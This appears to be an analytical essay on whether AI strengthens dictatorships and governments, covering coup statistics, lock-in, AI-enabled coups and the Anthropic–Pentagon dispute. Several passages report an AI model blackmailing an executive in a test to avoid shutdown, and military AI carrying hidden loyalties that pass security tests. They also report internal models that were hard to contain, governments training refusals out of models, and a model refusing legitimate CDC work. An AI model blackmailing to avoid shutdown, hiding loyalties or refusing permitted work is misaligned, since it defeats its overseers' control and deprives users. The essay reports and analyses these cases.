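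But, as Svolik points out, soldiers strong enough to crush the opposition are also strong enough to threaten the ruler, so once they become indispensable they can ask for more than their pay. Egypt's army runs a complex of businesses. Honduras's army brought a president to power in the 1950s and won complete control of its own budget and appointments. Tunisia's Ben Ali tried to avoid the problem by keeping his army small and poorly equipped, but that left him with less force when he needed it in 2011. A ruler with obedient machines would not have to choose between a dangerous army and a weak one. For most dictators, that might be a bigger attraction than being able to order the machines to commit atrocities.

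Machines are closer to replacing soldiers than to replacing police. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that the drones had attacked that way. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using drones and ground robots, without infantry. People controlled those machines remotely. Remote control is safer for the operators, but each of them can still refuse to take part.

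Police robots have been much less impressive. In 2023 the New York police leased a wheeled robot called the K5 to patrol the Times Square subway station at night. It couldn't climb stairs, and a human officer had to go with it. The department put it into storage after a few months. Police in the Chinese city of Wenzhou have tested a spherical robot that, according to its maker, can chase suspects through mud and water and fire a net at them, but it also went out with officers. In 2016 the Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a remote-controlled robot. Nobody has shown a robot that can reliably search a flat, handcuff a man who is resisting and get him down the stairs alive.

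It takes much less skill to kill someone than to arrest him, so a government may be able to automate a massacre well before it can automate policing. But ordinary repression consists mostly of arrests, searches and visits. Pei says that a government prefers to prevent unrest this way because shooting crowds harms the government and shows weakness. A ruler with armed drones and no reliable police could threaten a city but would struggle to enforce a curfew or collect taxes there.

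### How dictators usually fall

Popular uprisings are less dangerous to most dictators than the people they work with. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
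| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his 205 coups include the 1964 removal of Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev.

The pattern has changed since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and counted all the ways autocrats leave office, including elections, term limits and natural deaths. Military coups accounted for almost half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than a tenth in the last decade they studied, partly because there are now far fewer military regimes, in which coups are the usual way of changing leaders. The share of autocrats who left amid revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent. These shares are not comparable with Svolik's,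 because he left out leaders who departed peacefully. But they suggest that AI that protected rulers only from their generals would be less valuable now than it would have been in 1970.

AI might also protect rulers from other insiders. In Svolik's account, a dictator shares power with his allies only as long as they can credibly threaten to remove him. Without that threat, councils and term limits don't restrain him. A few rulers, such as Stalin after his purges, Mao in his later years and Fidel Castro, escaped this threat by gradually taking power from their allies until the allies could no longer remove them. This is rare because each attempt to take more power may provoke the allies to rebel while they still can. An army of machines that obeyed only the ruler would make such attempts much safer for him.

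Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Since AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, one generation could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next. A few officials might also get sole use of AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

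A democracy could lose a safeguard if machines replaced soldiers, who can refuse orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag legislators out and had not obeyed. Within about three hours, the legislators voted to end martial law. If those troops had been machines under Yoon's personal control, the vote might never have taken place.

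No one has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the case for taking it seriously is an argument about future technology. Its weakest assumption is that a leader could replace the people around him without their noticing. Generals can see what it would mean to give their jobs to software that obeys only the president, and they would have the most reason to object while they still commanded troops. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that there would be good military reasons for each step toward automation, especially if a rival country was automating its own forces. Secret loyalties are harder to guard against, because the generals would believe that the machines obeyed them.

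Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, that outsiders test it for hidden loyalties, and that developers train it to refuse to help with coups. These measures would restore some of the resistance that rulers can meet from human subordinates. But they depend on a government willing to adopt them, and an established dictator would have strong reasons not to.

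Coups rarely lead to democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 10 percent of successful coups between 1950 and 2012, compared with 45 percent of the revolts that brought down a leader. If AI protected dictators only from their own allies, their subjects would lose relatively few chances of becoming free. But they would lose any moderation that comes from a ruler's fear that his colleagues might remove him if his policies become disastrous enough to threaten them too.

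### Could it last forever?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the disasters from which humanity might never recover. Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a state of affairs that ordinary political means can no longer reverse.

AI could help a regime last much longer without making it permanent. A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has about a 13 percent chance of surviving for a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.2 percent, the regime would have an 82 percent chance of surviving for a century but only about a 14 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years. To make a regime permanent, AI would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including those that arise only once in many generations.

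In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan examined why totalitarian regimes have ended or loosened. The Nazi regime ended in military defeat. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and leaders with different ideas replaced them. Caplan therefore saw succession and the existence of freer, richer countries that made its failures obvious as the main weaknesses of totalitarian rule. He worried that technologies such as life extension for dictators and brain scans to test their heirs' loyalty might remove the first weakness, and that a world government would remove the second. His personal guess was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He thought the danger much smaller if the number of independent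 countries did not fall.

Caplan was not writing about AI that could govern by itself. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered that possibility in "AGI and Lock-In" (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the relevant work as well as people can. They argue that AGI could preserve a set of values almost perfectly, because a computer file, unlike a political doctrine, does not have to change as it passes from one generation to the next. An institution could keep many copies of an AI in different places, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. If a new situation raised doubts about what the founders would have wanted, the institution could ask an unaltered early copy. With enough AI workers and soldiers, the institution would not depend on the loyalty of anyone born later.

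They conclude that such an institution could pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The world's main powers would have to have agreed to set it up, or it would already have to be strong enough to defend itself against everyone else. It would also need AI that reliably has the goals its builders intended. The argument shows that death and forgetting, two familiar causes of political change, might stop operating, but not that anyone is likely to meet the other conditions.

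### Old age, rival states and money

Succession is already a problem for Xi Jinping. His predecessors expected to leave after ten years and promoted people they had worked with. Pei told Cheung that Xi, who plans to stay longer, has to choose from a younger generation he hardly knows, and that rules forbid senior officials in Beijing from socializing with one another. AI could read everything those officials write and look for signs of disloyalty, but it might miss someone like Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the Soviet party without showing his colleagues how far his reforms would go.

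A ruler might instead leave instructions to an AI and give it the power to enforce them after his death. This would deal with disloyal heirs, but he would have to trust the AI completely, because he could no longer correct it. His heirs and generals would also have to let him set it up, though most of them would presumably rather inherit the power themselves.

Rival states can bring down even a ruler who has nothing to fear from his allies, as the United States did with Saddam Hussein in 2003. This is uncommon, accounting for only 16 of Svolik's 303 cases, and nuclear weapons make it even less likely. Rivals have more influence as examples of a better life and as places where exiles can organize, but a government with good censorship can reduce both kinds of influence. In a world of several AI powers, competition would limit how far a dictator could let his country fall behind. It would not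 necessarily make any of these countries freer, since they could all be dictatorships that had learned from one another.

Economic failure doesn't reliably bring down dictators. Pei recalls that people predicted North Korea's collapse during its famine thirty years ago, but the regime is still in power. China's finances are now under strain. According to MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026), the government planned a record deficit of 5.89 trillion yuan for 2026, and interest took up almost a fifth of the central government's spending in 2025. Pei expects local governments to cut high-tech surveillance equipment first, just as unemployment adds names to the watch lists and informants ask for more money. He thinks the party would respond with harsher methods rather than relax its control.

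AI could help a ruler survive bad times. Reading messages costs much less than maintaining cameras, so it might be among the last things a government had to give up. If machines eventually did most of the work in the economy, the government could also live off them, much as some governments now live off oil, and strikes would no longer hurt it much. That would remove the protection Harari thought workers had, and is the development most likely to turn a long-lived dictatorship into a permanent one. But the country would then depend on chips and power stations, which a rival state could refuse to sell or destroy.

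### New people to depend on

A ruler who replaced 91,000 secret policemen with software would still need engineers to run it. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay well and watch closely than a whole secret police force. But by Svolik's reasoning, anyone who becomes indispensable gains power over the ruler, and an engineer who can change the instructions of every drone in the country is more dangerous than any single general has been. The engineer might need only a password, whereas a general who plots a coup has to persuade other officers, any of whom may betray him.

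The ruler could have AI do the engineering as well, or have one AI check another, but few people would then be left who could tell whether the systems still obeyed him. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that anyone who tries to seize power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it under control, so such a coup would also make it very easy for an AI with goals of its own to take over.

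There is some evidence that AI sometimes acts against the people in charge of it. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* describes a test in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive over an affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic designed the situation to see what the model would do, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But it does mean that replacing people with AI could leave a ruler with a principal-agent problem he understands less well than the old one, since he is usually much like his generals and so knows what they want.

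In a human army, one unit may refuse an order while others obey, which gives a ruler time to find more willing troops, as China's leaders did in 1989. A million machines running the same model would probably all make the same decision, so a ruler would face fewer small acts of disobedience but a greater risk that his entire force would stop working or change sides at once.

Some developers want AI to refuse as soldiers sometimes have. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands and refuse to help. This could matter a great deal in a country whose government has to use a company's model without modifying it. A government with its own model, or an open-weight one, could train the refusals out, as the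 European scientists did with DeepSeek's censorship. Its machines would then carry out any order, including one from a general who had stolen the ruler's access.

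## Who controls the strongest AI systems

Few governments have a leading model of their own to retrain. As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no government has announced anything comparable. In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The United States built its first atomic bombs in government-owned factories, but it gets these AI models from private companies. AI could therefore concentrate power while leaving much of it with companies.

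### Chips and data centres

Training a leading model and running it for customers takes huge numbers of specialized chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. It gives the estimates as equivalent numbers of H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
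|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, whose own AI models compete with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five developers in the table probably use less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI, so a government could find plenty of chips that those developers aren't using.

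Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but they are less powerful on average, partly because of American export controls. Private companies own most of the machines, but the US government has legal authority over most of the buildings that house them.

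### What a lead is worth

The best open-weight models are Chinese. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Test scores may make this gap look smaller than it is, since developers can train a model on the kinds of questions on the tests.

AI companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely. Outsiders cannot measure the gap between internal and public models. Staff were debating whether the companies should keep such models for their own use, which would probably widen the gap. A few executives might then have better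 AI than any government, unless officials got access too.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the task. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete by itself doubles every four months. A model eight months behind could then complete tasks only a quarter as long. That gap could be decisive in contests such as designing weapons, planning a military campaign, or searching for flaws in software that an opponent's AI is also searching, one to attack it and the other to defend it.

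A secret police force that reads people's messages is not in this kind of contest, because a cleverer model adds much less once the force has one that can tell a complaint from a call to protest. The force doesn't need many chips either. Suppose again that a government wants to read the 500 billion tokens that 100 million people write or say on the phone each day. A small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion calculations for each token it reads. An H100 chip can do roughly 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, enough to read 25,000 tokens, so about 230 H100s could keep up. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than seven thousand times that much computing power.

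The true number would be higher, because messages arrive unevenly and a better model needs more computation. But almost any government could afford ten times as many chips. Who controls the leading companies therefore matters little for this kind of surveillance, though it matters much more for breaking into well-defended computers or outplanning a rival army.

### The Pentagon's demand

The best-documented case of an AI company refusing a government began as a contract negotiation between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, later in a version called Claude Gov. The terms of use allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and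 carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

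Amodei defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

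Michael's objections were mostly practical. He wrote in a memo that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law required, and that the company wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. His complaint about that proposal was fair, because an officer in the middle of a battle can't wait for a company to answer the phone. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of its technology in a military operation, although Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

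In a post on X, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

This is a serious argument. American voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and few people would want arms manufacturers to choose which wars their country fights. But a company that refuses to sell to the Pentagon doesn't decide what the government may do, because the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. A refusal amounts to a veto only if nobody else sells anything nearly as good, so a company's power over a government depends on how far ahead its models are.

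In February 2026 the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted all lawful uses, and Hegseth told Anthropic's executives at a meeting on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised concerns like theirs. OpenAI made a deal hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*. The deal allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. To enforce these limits, OpenAI relied on existing law and on running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff. After public criticism, OpenAI added a sentence forbidding intentional surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly accepted similar terms that spring.

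The two companies' stated limits sound alike, but limits that follow the law change whenever the law changes or government lawyers reinterpret it. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even for uses the government considered lawful.

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give in. If it did not, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies supply things it considers essential, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning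 Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation made under one of those laws, Section 3252 of the military procurement code.

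On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Judge Lin found no evidence of such a risk. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what officials asked it. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. She also pointed out that officials who feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply them, or discussed working with it on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use in April.

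By then, the government's lawyers had retreated from some of what Hegseth announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for their other customers.

Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. This court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the beginning, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao said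 of the technology, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use, and the majority decided that neither word implies a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology industry association, quotes the majority's view that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She argued that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

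Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. Such refusals are a reason to test a model before relying on it, but a weaker argument against the two limits in the contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

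On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) reports that the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November. Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's ban on other federal agencies using Anthropic's products, but the appeals court's decision keeps the company out of military contracts.

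### Switching a model off

While these cases were under way, the government used a different power against the same company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials ordered it on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer.

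The government's letter cited national security without giving details, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials did not publish the letter. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. If so, the order did little to keep foreigners from getting this ability.

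The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after about three weeks. In return, Sobhan reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request, and Trump created a voluntary scheme that gives officials access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A model that a company keeps for itself might never pass through this scheme. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argues that companies tired of improvised orders may accept a system in which the government approves each new model, and that Anthropic wanted this all along.

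The June order also affected governments that depend on American AI. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch". A European finance ministry that uses an American model for tax inspections could lose access to it within hours because of a US government decision, whatever its own parliament wants. Most governments are in this position unless they use open-weight models. AI could therefore make the US government more powerful and many other governments weaker.

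### China's companies

Chinese AI companies have much less room to refuse their government. Since August 2023, anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The service's output must reflect "core socialist values". The agency had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024.

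To satisfy the censors, companies have to teach a model the official view as well as train it to refuse sensitive questions. The 2024 technical standard that requires these refusals also has a second set of questions, including some about China's political system, history and heroes, and allows the model to refuse no more than 5 percent of them. The model has to give acceptable answers to the rest.

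The Chinese government also has power over the companies themselves. In November 2020 it stopped the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized regulators. Government-backed funds hold small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which give the funds a say in how those subsidiaries are run. In 2025, regulators told Chinese technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, although the companies were short of computing power.

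Yet Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. The registration rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to files that foreigners run on their own computers. Publishing a model also makes commercial sense for a company with too few chips to serve customers around the world, because those who download it run it on their own chips. Foreign businesses that build on Chinese models also become less dependent on American ones.

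The Chinese government gives up some control in return. It cannot switch off a copy of a model on a computer in Berlin, or stop a user from retraining it to discuss the Tiananmen massacre. If officials decided that this loss of control outweighed the benefits, they could probably end the releases quickly. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed.

Open release also weakens a company's control over how governments use its models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could do little except object. Anthropic could at least withhold its next model from the Pentagon, but a company that publishes its models can't choose who uses them.

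### Command, constraint or merger

China's government clearly commands its AI companies. The American government has shown that it can make a company stop, but not that it can make one create something new. Anthropic switched off two models on the evening the government's order arrived, but Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Even if he had, he could have obtained the existing Claude more easily than a better one, because engineers who object to a project can resign. A government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals needs those engineers to keep working, so they would have some power even if it confiscated the data centres.

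Companies can restrain a government only if enough of them refuse. Suppose a government asks five suppliers for help with something abusive, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is only 33 percent. A refusal may also make the next company more likely to accept, because the contract is now available. Companies could agree to refuse together, but competition law makes such agreements risky and the public might not like the results. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) calls Anthropic's Project Glasswing a cartel, because a group of companies got early use of Mythos to protect their software while others went without. It still prefers this to waiting for the government to set limits.

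Limits trained into a model would be harder to get around than limits in a contract, because the model would refuse requests that violate them. But Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers only its general-access models, and the company says some models it trains for specialized purposes do not fully fit the constitution. A government that buys a specialized model may therefore get one that refuses fewer requests.

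People also might not be freer if companies did restrain the government. A company strong enough to stop the police from spying on citizens might also be strong enough to ignore a court or block a law it disliked. Voters would have even less influence over the company than over the police.

The third possibility is that governments and AI companies merge without either taking over the other. Governments have money, legal powers and secret data, while companies have the models and the people who understand them. The United States already shows signs of this. In June 2025 the army made four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta and OpenAI, part-time lieutenant colonels. Two months later the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Even Anthropic, in the middle of its lawsuits, briefed officials on Mythos and gave them access to it.

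For citizens, a merger could be worse than either of the other outcomes. In the dispute over Claude, each side had a reason to expose the other's conduct, so the public learned what the Pentagon had asked for and what Anthropic had refused. A company whose executives hold military rank and whose largest customer is the government has much less reason to reveal such requests and refusals, and officials who depend on its models have less reason to regulate it.

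The United States seems to be moving toward a merger mostly on the government's terms. Several companies have models of similar quality and compete for federal contracts, so officials can punish one and hire another. Only the government can order a model off the market. This could change if one company got far ahead, perhaps with a model it never released. Officials could not easily replace that company, so its refusal would matter much more than Anthropic's did in February. But they would also have a much stronger reason to take it over.

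## Whether law and institutions decide the outcome

Competition between AI companies lets officials replace any supplier that refuses them, so citizens depend heavily on courts and elections to restrain those officials. Some scholars think these institutions matter more than the technology. They argue that AI amplifies whatever political order it enters, helping unaccountable rulers control people and helping governments that answer to voters do what those voters allow.

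Carter and Carter's study of Huawei fits this view, since repression rose after the company's projects in autocracies but did not change consistently in democracies. But defenders of the view can make it untestable by saying, whenever a democracy abuses AI, that its institutions must already have been weak. To be testable, the view has to predict that the courts and legislatures that restrained the police before AI will continue to do so.

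### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that people are free only where a strong state faces an equally strong society. They call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes. An absent Leviathan is too weak to protect people from each other, while a despotic one can protect them but nobody can stop it from abusing them. One of their examples of an absent Leviathan is Lebanon, which has held no census since 1932 because its religious communities fear that a new count would change how they divide power.

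*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) graphs the theory with the power of civil society on one axis and that of the state on the other, each from 0 to 10. The corridor runs along the diagonal, where the two are about equal, and widens as both grow stronger because liberty is then easier to sustain. AI would push a country out of the corridor if it strengthened only the state, but could leave the country freer than before if it strengthened both.

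In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to AGI, which they think could push countries out of the corridor on either side. Cheap monitoring could make the state despotic, partly by letting it enforce every rule. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small violations. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from them, and in 2022 American regulators made the company remove it. Cities don't enforce the rule that strictly against human drivers, but a city with enough cameras could.

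On the other side, people and companies could use AI to make their affairs too complicated for officials to follow. They might create false identities or elaborate financial structures, or have billions of AI agents do more business than any regulator can check. In FAI's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, Samuel Hammond expects slow governments to break up or shrink to a few core functions by default. Justin Bullock's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* gives both dangers equal weight. It warns that criminals will "run circles around the government" if the government adopts AI too slowly, and that the government may end up spying on its citizens if it adopts AI too fast.

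No state has yet lost control of its territory because of AI, so the warning about an absent Leviathan is more speculative than the one about a despotic state. But there is already evidence that a weak administration can waste good AI. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in India of a model for detecting fake companies set up to evade tax. Inspectors confirmed that companies it flagged did not exist, yet the tax department often acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. People would also suffer if their government failed in this way, as Flavius Apion's tenants did under Justinian.

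The theory is less helpful about companies, which belong to society on the graph but may work for the state. A company that collects data on its customers and sells it to the police strengthens the state, even though no official collected the data.

### Buying what a judge might refuse

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant from a judge before they search someone's home or private papers. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment does not protect records a person has given to a business, such as a bank or a phone company. This "third-party doctrine" matters more now than when a bank knew only about a customer's cheques, because a phone gives dozens of companies enough information to reconstruct its owner's day.

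Much of this information passes through the advertising industry. When an app has space for an advertisement, it often sends the phone's location and an advertising ID number to an exchange, where companies bid for the space. Losing bidders can see the data too, and some keep it for brokers to combine and sell. The addresses where a phone spends every night and every weekday are usually enough to identify its owner, even though the ID number doesn't include a name.

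*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection bought location data from online advertising to follow phones over time. The data often comes from apps such as video games, dating services and fitness trackers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought similar tools that can monitor the phones in a whole neighbourhood. In March 2026, about 70 members of Congress asked for an investigation into ICE's purchases.

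Officers need a warrant to demand months of someone's location records from a phone company, but government lawyers have argued that they don't need one to buy records, because any company could buy them too. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have ended these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The scale of the purchases is also unclear. Intelligence agencies published their first report on theirs in September 2026, but *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) points out that federal law enforcement has published nothing comparable.

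AI makes these purchases more useful. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that when Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's mass data collection in 2013, the agency struggled to show that it had achieved much. Its best example involved an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The agency was collecting more data than it could analyze. Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents, argues that language models have removed this limit, and that how much the government watches people now depends only on policy and budgets. This slightly overstates the case, since officers still have to act on what the models find. But his argument explains why Anthropic told the Pentagon that obeying existing law would not protect Americans enough.

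### Joining the government's own files

American law used to keep federal databases apart. In the 1960s Congress resisted a plan for a national data centre, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricted what agencies could share with each other. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos", citing waste and fraud.

Immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses of data shared between agencies. In 2025 ICE asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and in August it received about 47,000. A federal judge ruled in November that the sharing was unlawful and stopped it, but ICE already had the addresses. Another judge stopped health officials from giving immigration agencies data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In December the judge allowed the officials to share basic details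 such as addresses.

The government also expanded SAVE, a system for checking immigrants' eligibility for benefits, by linking it to Social Security records. States can now use it to check whole voter rolls for noncitizens. Noncitizens are a tiny share of registered voters, so even rare errors can produce many false alarms. In Travis County, Texas, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 voters the system flagged had already proved their citizenship. A county that checks each case can correct such mistakes before removing anyone from the roll.

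ICE combines these files with what it buys. Alston and Carugati's *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* cites 2022 research that found ICE could use utility records to locate three in four American adults and had access to driver's licence data for a similar share. Its agents now carry an app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government photographs. The app once gave agents two different wrong names for the same woman. Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) describes a leaked list of dozens of other tools available to the agency.

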